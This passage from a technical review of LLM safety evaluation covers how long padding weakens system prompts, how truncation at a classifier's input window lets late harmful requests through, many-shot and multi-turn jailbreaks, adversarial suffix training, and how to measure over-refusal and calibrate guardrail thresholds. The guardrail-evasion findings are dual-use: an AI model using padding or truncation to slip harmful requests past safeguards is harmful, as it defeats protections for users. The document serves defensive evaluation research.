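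Text that separates a system prompt from the request can weaken the prompt's effect. When a model writes a token, its attention mechanism gives a weight to each earlier token, and thousands of extra tokens can leave less weight for the system prompt. *Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) cites earlier work in which attention to the system prompt decayed over long dialogues.

A different problem for guardrails is the input window, the largest number of tokens that a classifier can process at once. Zizzo and colleagues list how guardrails handle prompts of different lengths as one of the practical differences between them. One of their classifiers is based on BERT, which has a window of 512 tokens. If the software cuts off everything after that, a harmful request that starts at token 2,000 never reaches the classifier. The classifier then flags such prompts only as often as it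 flags their harmless openings, however good it is on short prompts.

An operator can avoid the cut-off by splitting the text into windows and blocking it if any window is flagged, but this gives the guardrail more chances of a false alarm. A text of 10,240 tokens makes 20 windows of 512. If the guardrail wrongly flags 1% of harmless windows and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

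1 − 0.99^20 = 18%.

Windows from one document resemble each other, so their errors are probably not independent, and the false positive rate for the whole document is somewhere between 1% and 18%. To guarantee a rate near 1%, the operator would have to lower the false positive rate per window to about 0.05% by raising the threshold, which would miss more harmful requests. Averaging the scores instead of blocking on the highest one reduces false alarms, but it also combines a harmful window's high score with the low scores of the others. If one window scores 0.9 and the other 19 score 0.05, the average is only 0.09.

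### System prompts and steering with long padding

Lowet and Kurzeja found a clear case in which length changed the ranking of two kinds of defence. They were testing a new defence, which they call a constitutional adapter. Claude Opus 5 wrote about 18,000 stories and advice conversations based on Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, with no harmful requests or jailbreaks among them. They used these to train two kinds of small add-on for a model: low-rank adapters, which adjust some of its weights, and steering vectors whose strength varies from token to token. They also trained control add-ons on texts about careful work with no ethical content, and subtracted these from the first add-ons to remove effects that come only from the format of the training text.

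They compared these add-ons with three simpler defences: a three-sentence safety prompt, a system prompt of about 7,700 tokens that summarises the constitution, and refusal steering along one fixed direction. The main tests used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and 259 requests from HarmBench and JailbreakBench. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers using StrongREJECT's instructions.

The table shows by how many percentage points each defence lowered the attack success rate (ASR) without padding. The first column of figures is the average over four fixed single-turn attacks. The second covers one of these attacks, a pair of public templates that tell the model to reverse its refusals. Figures for the add-ons are averages over three training runs.

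| Defence | Four attacks | The two templates |
|---|---|---|
| Safety prompt | 22 | 21 |
| Constitution prompt | 23 | 43 |
| Refusal steering | 24 | 34 |
| Steering trained on the constitution | 26 | 50 |
| Steering, control subtracted | 23 | 31 |
| Low-rank adapter trained on the constitution | 32 | 53 |
| Low-rank adapter, control subtracted | 31 | 55 |

On average, the two prompts were about as good as refusal steering. On the templates, the constitution prompt was 9 points better.

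To test the effect of length, Lowet and Kurzeja used only the templates and put harmless text between the system prompt and the attack. The text was 8,192, 16,384, 32,768 or 65,536 tokens from *The Horse in History*, a 1908 book. They compared each defence with the undefended model under the same padding. Prompting helped less as the padding grew, and eventually the prompted model did worse than the undefended one. Refusal steering and the add-ons trained on the constitution, which act on every token, stayed effective at all lengths. Add-ons trained only on the control corpus did worse than the undefended model at every length, so changing the model at every token isn't enough by itself.

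The undefended model's ASR also changed, from 55.2% without padding to 47.5%, 49.4%, 54.1% and 64.1% as the padding grew. With 259 requests, the initial fall could be chance, but the rise of almost 17 points from lowest to highest is too large to be chance. An evaluator who compared a padded defence with an unpadded baseline would mistake this change for an effect of the defence.

### How far the reversal generalises

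Lowet and Kurzeja suggest that the system prompt loses influence because the padding separates it from the attack. This would explain why its benefit shrinks towards zero, but not why prompting ends up worse than no defence. The safety prompt also tells the model to help "fully, directly, and without hedging" with legitimate requests, and this instruction may have kept its influence longer than the one to refuse, though the experiment doesn't test this.

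The experiment also can't separate the effect of total length from that of the distance between the system prompt and the attack, because the attack always comes last and every extra token adds to both. Repeating the system prompt just before the attack would help separate them. If that restored the defence at 65,536 tokens, distance would be the likely cause of the failure.

Lowet and Kurzeja don't report results for harmless requests with padding, which would show whether padding made the steered model more inclined to refuse anything. That could happen because steering acts on every token, so a longer input contains more steered tokens. Even without padding, refusal steering increased refusals of XSTest's safe prompts by 10 points, compared with 5 for the safety prompt and 8 for the constitution prompt.

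The padding results come from one small model with an unusual design. Three-quarters of its layers use linear attention, which compresses earlier text into a fixed-size summary instead of weighing each token separately. Distance may have a different effect in a standard transformer. The choice of attack also matters. Lowet and Kurzeja left the other three attacks out of the padding test because padding alone greatly changed how well those attacks worked against the undefended model.

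Other evidence also supports the idea that harmless text can weaken refusals. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that fill the context with examples of an assistant answering harmful questions. They tested Llama and Qwen models on 50 requests with up to 128,000 tokens of context. On the Llama models, harmless examples produced a higher attack success rate than harmful ones at every length. Ordinary prose and meaningless text also worked, often better than the harmful examples. Changing the total length made more difference than changing the number of examples at a fixed length.

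In most models, however, the ASR peaked between 512 and 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum length. When the filler was continuous prose, the early peak came between 4,096 and 16,384 tokens. An evaluator who tested only two lengths could therefore find that added length strengthens a defence, weakens it or has no effect, depending on which two lengths they chose.

Most of these runs also began with an adversarial instruction, so they don't show the effect of length alone. With a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted, although the ASR still rose near the maximum length. Part of that rise may have occurred because Kim and colleagues kept only requests that the models refused without filler, so the ASR started near zero and had almost no room to fall.

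The position of the adversarial instruction also counts against the theory that distance alone explains why system prompts fail. The instruction came at the start of the input, before all the filler, so if distance simply weakened instructions, it should have been weakest and the ASR low at 128,000 tokens. Lowet and Kurzeja padded the input of a different model, so the two results can both be right, but distance is probably not the whole mechanism.

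Lowet and Kurzeja also cite *When Refusals Fail* (2025), by Hadeliya and colleagues, as evidence that long harmless context weakens safety behaviour. That paper is about agents, which accumulate long contexts as they carry out tasks over many steps. Together, these studies are good evidence that results on short prompts may not hold on long ones. Only the padding experiment supports the narrower claim that steering outlasts prompting.

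### Training on short suffixes to stop long ones

A defence can also perform well on attacks much longer than those it was trained on. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) studied adversarial training, in which developers generate jailbreaks during training and teach the model to refuse them. They asked how long the jailbreak suffixes used in training need to be, because longer ones take more memory and time to generate.

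They first proved a result about a much simpler system, a one-layer transformer with linear attention that learns to solve linear regression problems from examples in its input. The attacker appends M further examples and can alter each of them slightly. If M_train is the number of altered examples in training and M_test the number in the attack, the trained model's error is at most

O(d) + O(d² ÷ N) + O(N² × M_test² ÷ M_train⁴),

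where N is the number of original examples, d is the number of values in each, and O(x) means no more than some constant times x. Only the last term depends on the length of the attack. It is N² times the fourth power of √M_test ÷ M_train, so if the attack becomes four times as long, doubling the training length keeps the bound the same.

This is an upper limit on the error, so the actual error need not follow the ratio. The proof also assumes that the attack's length is at most a fixed multiple of the original input's length, so that the attack doesn't dominate the rest of the input.

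Fu and colleagues then trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on GCG suffixes of 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. The test set had 100 requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, and an attack counted as successful if any of ten answers to a request was harmful. When the attack was also GCG, the attack success rate correlated with the ratio of the square root of the attack suffix length to the training suffix length, with a correlation above 0.7 on all five models. With four other suffix attacks, the correlation was weak or absent on several models, in many cases because the success rate was close to zero at every length.

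They also trained a larger model, Vicuna 13B. The table shows the ASR of GCG against it.

| Training | 5-token suffix | 20 tokens | 60 tokens | 120 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| On 5-token suffixes | 11% | 30% | 55% | 68% |
| On 20-token suffixes | 12% | 11% | 6% | 7% |

The two trained versions look equally good on 5-token suffixes but differ by 61 points at 120 tokens, so a test with only the shortest suffix would have missed nearly all of this difference. The 20-token version stayed effective at 120 tokens, six times its training length. On the five smaller models, training took 12 to 14 hours with 20-token suffixes and 18 to 20 hours with 50-token suffixes.

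Fu and colleagues compared their defence with Circuit Breakers, the gibberish-producing defence mentioned earlier. On Mistral 7B, GCG succeeded on 20% to 28% of requests against Circuit Breakers, depending on the suffix length, and on 6% to 11% against their model trained on 20-token suffixes. Their defence had an advantage because it was trained on GCG suffixes, but it also did better against BEAST, a suffix attack it hadn't trained on, which succeeded on 8% to 13% of requests, compared with 19% to 27% against Circuit Breakers.

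On Llama 3 8B the two defences performed similarly overall, but which one did better against GCG seemed to depend on suffix length. With 5-token suffixes, Circuit Breakers had an ASR of 3% and the model trained on 30-token suffixes had 11%. With 120-token suffixes, the figures were 7% and 1%. This reversal may be due to chance, because an unpaired exact test gives p-values of about 0.05 and 0.06 for the two gaps, which are among the largest of many comparisons.

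These findings are consistent with the padding experiment. Fu and colleagues' defence is in the model's weights, so padding can't separate it from the request the way it can separate a system prompt, which has a fixed place in the text. They also lengthened the attack itself, to at most 120 tokens, while Lowet and Kurzeja kept the attack the same and added up to 65,536 tokens of harmless text. The theorem and the suffix experiments don't establish whether adversarial training would withstand such padding.

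Training on longer suffixes helped against some attacks that don't use a suffix, but not all. On Vicuna 7B, training cut the success rate of PAIR, which rewrites the whole prompt, from 84% to between 42% and 55%, but 50-token suffixes worked no better than 5-token ones. The success rate of DeepInception, the nested-fiction attack, fell from 76% to 39% after training on 5-token suffixes, to 15% with 10 tokens, and to zero with 20 or more.

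### Conversations of many turns

Lowet and Kurzeja also tested their defences in conversations. They used two attacks, Crescendo and ActorAttack, in which another language model gradually leads the conversation towards the request and adapts to the replies. Crescendo allowed 10 turns and up to 10 retries, and ActorAttack typically used 21 to 27 queries. PAIR, included here for comparison, also adapts to the replies, but it sends each of its 15 attempts as a fresh single-turn prompt. The figures below the first row are percentage-point reductions in ASR.

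| Defence | PAIR | Crescendo | ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ASR) | 44.3% | 99.2% | 95.0% |
| Safety prompt | 18.1 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| Constitution prompt | 25.4 | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| Refusal steering | 40.6 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| Low-rank adapter, control subtracted | 41.2 | 23.9 | 36.2 |
| Steering, control subtracted | 30.5 | 15.3 | 44.0 |

Refusal steering stopped nearly all of PAIR's otherwise successful attacks but fewer than a tenth of Crescendo's. Judged on PAIR alone, it would seem as good as the low-rank adapter. The constitution prompt beat refusal steering by 9 points on the fixed templates but trailed it by almost 8 points on Crescendo. Even with the low-rank adapter, Crescendo's attack success rate was about 75%, and the reduction ranged from 16 to 34 points across training runs.

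These differences can't all come from the number of turns. Crescendo and ActorAttack also made more queries than PAIR, used different strategies, and broke the undefended model far more often. Lowet and Kurzeja cite a 2024 study by Li and colleagues in which several defences with attack success rates near zero on automated single-turn attacks failed against people who could use many turns. That comparison also changed the attacker, from automated methods to people.

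To isolate the effect of turns, an evaluator could save the conversations and resend each one as a single message containing all the user's text in the same order. If the defence fails on the conversation but holds on the single message, the division into turns or the model's earlier replies contributed to the failure. Sending a transcript that includes those replies as one message would help to separate these explanations. The evaluator could also run a new adaptive attack in each format, with the same number of queries, to measure what an attacker gains from holding a conversation.

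### A test that isolates length

An evaluator can measure the effect of surrounding text by keeping everything else fixed:

1. Choose the requests, for example 200 harmful and 200 harmless, and use the same ones at every length. If the test includes an attack, keep its text the same too.
2. Collect padding that matches the requests in style and setting, such as an email thread for a request that arrives by email. Use several documents, so that the result doesn't depend on one book, and check that the guardrail doesn't flag them on their own.
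3. Pad every request, harmless ones included, to several total lengths, such as 1,024, 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536 tokens, and keep an unpadded version. Add lengths just below and above the guardrail's input window if its size is known.
4. At each length, put the request near the beginning, in the middle and at the end. For a system prompt, add a condition that repeats the prompt beside the request.
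5. Run the undefended model under every condition.
6. As with jailbreaks, give the judge only the original request and the answer.

Varying the position as well as the length helps to show why a defence fails.

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| A guardrail misses requests beyond a certain token, whatever the total length | The input window ends there |
| A system prompt fails after long padding but works when repeated beside the request | Distance between the system prompt and the request |
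| A defence fails at every position once the input is long | Total length |
| The system refuses more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones | A general tendency to refuse long inputs, or false alarms from extra windows |

With four padded lengths, three positions and one unpadded version, each request appears in 13 prompts, so 400 requests require 5,200 prompts and about 104 million input tokens per defence, excluding the repeated system prompts. The longest inputs account for three-quarters of those tokens, so using a random half of the requests at that length would reduce the total by more than a third. The evaluator should again compute standard errors by request and compare lengths in pairs.

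Plotting ASR and over-refusal against length, with separate curves for each defence, is better than reporting a single average, which would depend on how many prompts of each length the evaluator happened to include. Suppose a system prompt has an ASR of 10% on short inputs and 70% on long ones, while steering has 25% on both. If a tenth of the test prompts are long, the system prompt averages 16% and looks better than steering. If half are long, it averages 40% and looks worse. The two are equal when a quarter of the prompts are long, so a developer who knows the lengths of real inputs can work out which defence would have the lower ASR on them.

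## Choosing harmless prompts and measuring over-refusal

A defence that refuses every prompt has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero. Less extreme defences can also lower the ASR partly by refusing more prompts in general, including harmless ones. Cui and colleagues gave several models a system prompt that asked for helpful and safe answers, then tested them on OR-Bench. GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate rose by about 35 percentage points on harmful prompts and about 55 points on harmless ones. Mistral Large's rose by about 20 and 10 points. A test that used only harmful prompts would make the system prompt look like a better defence for GPT-3.5 Turbo than for Mistral Large.

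Studies disagree on how closely refusing harmless prompts is linked to answering harmful ones. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models and found a correlation of −0.03 between over-refusal and harmful answers, which they take as evidence that the two errors are nearly independent. But their figure depends on one model, Airavata, which refused 41% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts and still gave harmful answers to 12% of the harmful ones. Without Airavata, the correlation in the published rates is about −0.4, so models that refuse more harmless prompts may well give fewer harmful answers, though with 20 models this could still be chance. The link is too loose for an evaluator to infer one error rate from the other.

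### Ordinary prompts and borderline prompts

Ordinary harmless prompts, such as requests for recipes, summaries and help with code, make up most traffic. The refusal rate on them shows how often a defence blocks everyday use. This rate is usually low. Cui and colleagues note that random samples from standard datasets produce very few refusals, so a few hundred ordinary prompts may not be enough to show a difference between two defences.

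Borderline prompts, such as XSTest's "How do I kill a Python process?", look harmful but aren't. They produce more refusals than other harmless prompts and help show what triggers refusals. XSTest has ten types of safe prompt, with 25 prompts of each type. When Röttger and colleagues tested Llama 2 with its original system prompt, it fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that put a violent or illegal act in a safe setting, such as a video game, but three of the 25 about public information. GPT-4 fully refused 13 of the 25 questions about fictional characters' private details and no more than two of any other type.

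XSTest's unsafe prompts are minimal edits of the safe ones, such as asking how to kill a person instead of a process. A defence that refuses both versions is probably reacting to the word "kill". *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) extends this design to 12 prompt types, with 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts, and adds a set of conversations that test whether a model takes earlier context into account.

The refusal rate on borderline prompts differs from the rate that users experience across all their prompts. Suppose 1% of traffic is borderline, and a defence refuses 40% of those prompts and 0.1% of the rest. Its over-refusal rate is then 0.01 × 40% + 0.99 × 0.1%, or about 0.5%. Four-fifths of these refusals come from the borderline prompts, so an evaluator needs to test both borderline and ordinary prompts and report the results separately.

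### Recognising a refusal

A judge that looks for harmful answers can't measure over-refusal, because a refusal is a harmless answer. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 usually understated over-refusal on XSTest compared with a search for refusal phrases.

Such searches are unreliable for finding harmful answers, as the earlier examples of translated jailbreaks showed, but they are better at finding refusals. Cui and colleagues found that keyword matching differed from GPT-4's verdicts by 2.4% on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1.2% on those from Llama 3 70B. Al Hasan and Biswas used two language models as judges. The correlation between the two judges' results was 0.99 for over-refusal rates but only 0.36 for rates of harmful answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on ToxiGen, a set of statements about demographic groups, the two judges' results were 8.6% and 8.7% for over-refusal,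 but 0.11% and 1.12% for harmful answers.

The human check doesn't show which judge was better. One author labelled 50 answers on which the judges disagreed, and reportedly agreed with the first judge on 47 and the second on 41. These counts can't both be right, because a label can't match both judges when they disagree, so the total should be at most 50.

### The same models on OR-Bench and XSTest

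Al Hasan and Biswas ran each model on about 80,000 harmless prompts from OR-Bench and the 250 in XSTest. They seem to have calculated their XSTest rates by dividing by 450, the size of the full set including its 200 unsafe prompts, instead of by 250, because every rate they publish corresponds to a whole number of prompts out of 450 and many do not correspond to a whole number out of 250. The last column of this table corrects for this.

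| Model | OR-Bench | XSTest, as published | XSTest, out of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 4.2% | 7.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 10.4% | 9.8% | 17.6% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 9.5% | 8.9% | 16.0% |
| Teuken 7B | 4.6% | 11.1% | 20.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

Airavata has by far the highest over-refusal rate on OR-Bench and one of the lower rates on XSTest. Teuken has the highest rate on XSTest but refuses about a ninth as many prompts as Airavata on OR-Bench. These gaps are much too large to be due to chance, with or without the correction. For Llama 2 and Falcon 3, the correction changes which of the two prompt sets produces more refusals.

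Al Hasan and Biswas attribute such differences to what the sets test. OR-Bench has prompts whose intent is ambiguous, while XSTest has prompts whose intent is clear but which contain alarming words. A model that avoids sensitive subjects would do badly on OR-Bench, and one that reacts to individual words would do badly on XSTest. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't vary the two properties separately.

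Averaging the two sets hides the difference. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) averages results on 962 filtered OR-Bench prompts and 214 XSTest prompts into a single over-refusal figure. Averaging the rates above would give 12.7% for Falcon 3 and 12.3% for Teuken, although Falcon 3 refuses twice as many OR-Bench prompts as Teuken.

### Whether OR-Bench's prompts are harmless

Cui and colleagues used the language model Mixtral to write 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, and then rewrite each one as five prompts that only look harmful. Three other models voted on whether each prompt was safe. If they voted that a prompt was unsafe, a model without safety training answered it, and the prompt could still be included if the answer was safe.

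The set's main advantage is its size of 80,000 prompts, about four for each original request. Even if verdicts on prompts from the same request have a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is 80,000 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.3), or about 42,000, which is enough to detect differences of less than a percentage point.

Beyer and colleagues call many of the prompts ambiguous because they resemble common jailbreaks, so a developer may want a model to refuse them. In their example, a user asks how to write an email that resembles a phishing attempt, in order to understand the warning signs.

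In *ORFuzz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 20 volunteers whether prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench's hard subset were harmful, using a tenth of each. The hard subset consists of the roughly 1,000 OR-Bench prompts that at least three large models had refused. The volunteers judged about half of the OR-Bench prompts harmful. They were almost evenly split on 32% of them, with between 40% and 60% calling the prompt harmful (counting "not sure" as half a vote). On average, 53% of the volunteers considered an OR-Bench prompt harmful, compared with 17% for a safe prompt from XSTest.

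Cui and colleagues' own estimate is that only 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote are harmful. It assumes that a tenth of prompts were harmful beforehand, and that the vote passes 16% of those and 96% of harmless ones:

(100 × 0.16) ÷ (900 × 0.96 + 100 × 0.16) = 1.8%.

Both figures could be right, because models are more likely to refuse the harmful prompts that slipped through, which concentrates them in the hard subset. Suppose 1,440 of the 80,000 prompts (1.8%) are harmful, and that 35% of the harmful prompts but only 0.65% of the harmless ones are each refused by at least three models. The hard subset would then contain 504 harmful prompts and 511 harmless ones, so selecting for difficulty would have raised the labelling error from 1.8% to about 50%.

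The volunteers' judgements aren't conclusive either. Cui and colleagues got worse labels from human workers than from models, which they attributed to prompts that need specialist knowledge. Zhang and colleagues were also arguing for their own benchmark. Still, if ordinary readers disagree this much about the prompts, a refusal is weak evidence of a fault.

The effect on scores may be smaller than the dispute suggests. Cui and colleagues report that Gemma 2 9B refused 80% of the hard subset and Llama 3.1 8B refused 31%. In the volunteers' sample, 32% of the prompts were harmless and refused by Gemma, and 13% were harmless and refused by Llama. About half of the prompts were harmless, so Gemma refused roughly 65% of the harmless ones and Llama roughly 27%. The gap between the models is still large, though the two studies counted refusals differently.

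XSTest's prompts are clearer, but three of the five models tested over-refused none of those in the volunteers' sample. An evaluator who needs prompts both clear and difficult can ask several people to label candidates before running any defence, keep the prompts that nearly everyone considers harmless, and report the disputed ones separately. Beyer and colleagues suggest searching collections of real chats for harmless prompts that a model refused.

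### False positives that an average hides

Even clearly harmless prompts can give misleading results if they all come from similar sources. SmoothLLM is a defence that makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt, so that an optimised suffix stops working. The original paper, *SmoothLLM* (2023), tested its side effects on four sets: InstructionFollowing, PIQA, OpenBookQA and ToxiGen. The side effects looked modest. On PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, accuracy with one setting fell from 76.7% to 70.3% on Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% on Vicuna.

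In IBM's comparison of 15 defences, Zizzo and colleagues used a wider range of harmless prompts and found that SmoothLLM's false positives were concentrated on XSTest and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that people had typed into Google. SmoothLLM's original evaluation had included neither set. The BoolQ result is more surprising, since its questions needn't look dangerous. Zizzo and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", so some of the false positives may be answers in which the model apologised for not understanding a garbled question. Those answers would be unhelpful, but they aren't over-refusals in the usual sense.

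A false positive rate (FPR) pooled across datasets can hide a failure on a small one. Zizzo and colleagues kept a fifth of XSTest for testing, which leaves about 50 safe prompts among the 9,543 harmless ones in that group of datasets. Wrongly flagging all 50 would raise a defence's FPR by only about half a percentage point.

### Precision and the share of harmful prompts

The same study illustrates how the mix of prompts changes precision, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. Granite Guardian's precision was 0.905 on one group of datasets and 0.398 on the other, although its detection rate was slightly higher on the second.

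| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 1,844 | 376 |
| Harmless prompts | 9,543 | 10,327 |
| Detection rate | 0.916 | 0.944 |
| Precision | 0.905 | 0.398 |
| Harmful prompts flagged | 1,689 | 355 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 177 | 537 |
| FPR | 1.9% | 5.2% |

The last three rows are calculated from the first four. In the first group, Granite Guardian flagged 0.916 × 1,844 = 1,689 harmful prompts. These were 90.5% of all the prompts it flagged, so it flagged 1,689 ÷ 0.905 = 1,866 in total, of which 177 were harmless. Dividing 177 by the 9,543 harmless prompts in the group gives an FPR of 1.9%.

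Precision fell partly because the FPR rose and partly because the second group has fewer harmful prompts. The ratio of correct to false alarms separates the two causes:

correct alarms ÷ false alarms = (detection rate ÷ FPR) × (harmful prompts ÷ harmless prompts).

This ratio fell from 9.5 to 0.66, a factor of 14.4. The number of harmful prompts per harmless one fell by a factor of 5.3 and the FPR rose by a factor of 2.8, while a slightly better detection rate offset a small part of the drop. The scarcity of harmful prompts was therefore the larger cause. Precision would have dropped to 0.64 if only the mix of prompts had changed, and to 0.78 if only the detection rate and FPR had changed.

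If only one prompt in a thousand is harmful, as may be the case in real traffic, the first group's detection rate and FPR give a precision of under 5%, or about 20 false alarms for every harmful prompt caught. An operator can use the formula to estimate precision for any mix of harmful and harmless prompts, but only if the FPR on the test prompts also holds for the operator's own users.

### A threshold that fails on real users

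Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals, along with a windowed perplexity filter, on four language models. The harmful prompts came from twelve jailbreak families. The harmless ones came from Dolly, a curated set of instructions; ToxicChat, a set of real queries to an online demo of Vicuna; and WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

They first set each detector's threshold at the score that 5% of 200 Dolly prompts exceeded, then applied it to 500 harmless prompts from each of the other sources. For comparison, they set a second threshold the same way on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts and tested it on 500 others. These are the results on Llama 2, with detection rates averaged over the twelve families.

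| Detector | FPR on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Detection, Dolly threshold | Detection, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 48.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 34.3% | 25.2% |

With the Dolly threshold, MTK appears to catch 96.5% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%, but its FPR on real users' prompts is almost five times that. MTK's FPR on those prompts ranged from 11.6% to 27.2% across the four language models. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model had an FPR above 5%.

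A threshold set on only 200 prompts could by chance give an FPR of up to about 9%, which could explain the results for GradSafe and HiddenDetect in the table but not the other three. Tehabsim and colleagues also set MTK's threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat and got a lower FPR than with Dolly, so the main problem was the source of the prompts. One reason is that MTK and the linear probe use Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, which gives other Dolly prompts unusually low scores. This can't explain the perplexity filter's result, but curated instructions may also be tidier than what people type into a chatbot.

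Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat, though not perfectly. Neither set represents every service, and WildChat's harmless labels come from an automatic process.

The choice of threshold also changes which detector looks best. With the Dolly threshold, MTK beats GradSafe by 19 points, largely because MTK flags many more prompts of every kind. With the ToxicChat threshold, every detector in the table has an FPR between 4% and 6% on held-out ToxicChat prompts, and GradSafe beats MTK by almost 13 points.

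### Why a high AUC can go with poor detection

AUC equals the average detection rate over all FPRs from 0% to 100%. FPRs below 1% make up only a hundredth of that average, so a detector could catch nothing in that range and still have an AUC of 0.99. If every jailbreak in a family scores higher than 970 of 1,000 harmless prompts and lower than the other 30, the AUC is 0.97. A threshold that allows 50 false positives catches the whole family, but one that allows 10 catches none.

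MTK's results, again averaged over the twelve families, show how large the gap can be.

| Language model | AUC | Detection at 5% FPR | Detection at 1% FPR | Actual FPR at the 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% | 0.6% |
| Mistral | 0.943 | 60.8% | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Llama 2 | 0.935 | 57.0% | 12.5% | 1.4% |
| Vicuna | 0.912 | 55.4% | 36.9% | 2.0% |

MTK has its lowest AUC on Vicuna, but also its highest detection rate at the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate (FPR). The higher detection rate is probably due in part to the higher actual FPR on Vicuna. With 500 harmless test prompts, an FPR of 1% is five false positives, and the 95% interval runs from 0.3% to 2.3%, so comparisons at this level need several thousand harmless prompts. Even so, no detector based on internal signals had an average detection rate above 41.6% at the 1% threshold on any of the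 four models.

Detection can be much worse for individual families than on average. On Llama 2, MTK had an AUC of 0.902 for requests translated into Zulu, but it detected 3.4% of them at an FPR of 5%. That AUC would correspond to a detection rate of about 57% if the scores of harmful and harmless prompts followed bell curves of equal width.

A detector's results also depend on the examples it compares prompts with. MTK compares each prompt with 800 harmless and 800 harmful examples. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the harmful ones with prompts in the style of SAA, the template-and-suffix family, and reset the threshold. On Llama 3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of SAA fell from 44% to 32%, and the average for the others fell from 47% to under 10%. MTK's developers published results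 for one random selection of examples per language model. Compared with 50 random selections, the published one had the highest average AUC on three of the models and the second highest on the fourth, so a typical selection would do worse.

### Setting thresholds and comparing defences

1. Collect harmless prompts that resemble the expected traffic in topic, language and length, including any long inputs, which can cause more false alarms. Have people remove any harmful prompts before running a defence.
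2. Divide these prompts into a calibration set and a test set, keeping all of one user's prompts together. Add a separate borderline set, also labelled in advance.
3. Choose an FPR that the service can tolerate. At 1%, a service with a million harmless prompts a day would wrongly block 10,000 of them.
4. Set each guardrail's threshold on the calibration set, leave it fixed, and measure the actual FPR on the test set. With 5,000 test prompts and 50 false positives, the 95% interval is about 0.7% to 1.3%.
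5. Report the FPR for each source of harmless prompts, and the detection rate for each attack family at the same threshold. Use the expected share of harmful prompts to estimate precision.
6. Compare defences at the same measured FPR. If guardrail A only returns yes or no and has an FPR of 3%, set guardrail B's threshold to give 3% on the same prompts.

Safety training and system prompts have no threshold to adjust, so an evaluator has to compare their ASR and over-refusal rates together. If one system prompt has an ASR of 10% and an over-refusal rate of 2%, and another has 15% and 4%, the first is better on these prompts. If the second instead has 15% and 1%, the choice depends on how much harm the developer would accept to avoid refusing one more harmless prompt in a hundred.

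## Comparing defences across prompt sets and testing for rank reversals

A rank reversal occurs when defence A beats defence B on one prompt set and loses to it on another. In studies described earlier, a long system prompt did better than steering on short inputs and worse on long ones, and rewording a judge's instructions reversed the ranking of two models. A developer who can deploy only one defence needs to know why the order changed, because the right response depends on the cause.

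### Chance, mix and interaction

Some reversals are due to chance. Suppose defence A has a true failure rate of 10% on any prompt set and defence B has one of 12%, and an evaluator tests both on two sets of 200 prompts. If their failures are independent, there is roughly a one in three chance that A comes out ahead on one set and B on the other. Larger sets would make this less likely.

Rankings can also reverse when two prompt sets contain the same types of prompt in different proportions. For example, one set might be mostly plain harmful requests and the other mostly jailbreaks. Each defence performs the same on a given type in both sets, and only the averages change.

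The remaining cause is an interaction between defence and prompt type, meaning the gap between A and B depends on the type of prompt. If A is better on plain requests and B is better on jailbreaks, their ranking will reverse between a set of one type and a set of the other, however large the sets are.

A change of mix can only reverse a ranking if there is already an interaction. Let d₁ be A's lead over B on plain requests, d₂ its lead on jailbreaks (negative if B is ahead), and w the share of plain requests. A's overall lead is

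w × d₁ + (1 − w) × d₂.

If d₁ and d₂ are both positive, this is positive for every w. The order can change with the mix only when d₁ and d₂ have opposite signs, as in the earlier example of short and long inputs.

All this assumes that both defences are tested on the same prompts. When a reader compares figures from two papers that used different mixes of prompts, a defence that is worse on every type of prompt can still appear better overall, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. Suppose A fails on 10% of plain requests and 50% of jailbreaks, and B fails on 15% and 60%. If A's developers used a set with 80% jailbreaks and B's used one with 20%, the published attack success rates (ASRs) would be 42% for A and 24% for B.

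### Prompt Guard 2 against Llama Guard 3

Fomin's results include a clear interaction between two of Meta's guardrails. The table also includes the linear probe described earlier. Fomin tested the probe on datasets left out of its training, at thresholds that match each guardrail's false positive rate (FPR).

| Detector | FPR | Plain harmful requests detected | Jailbreaks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
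| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% |
| Linear probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% |
| Linear probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% |

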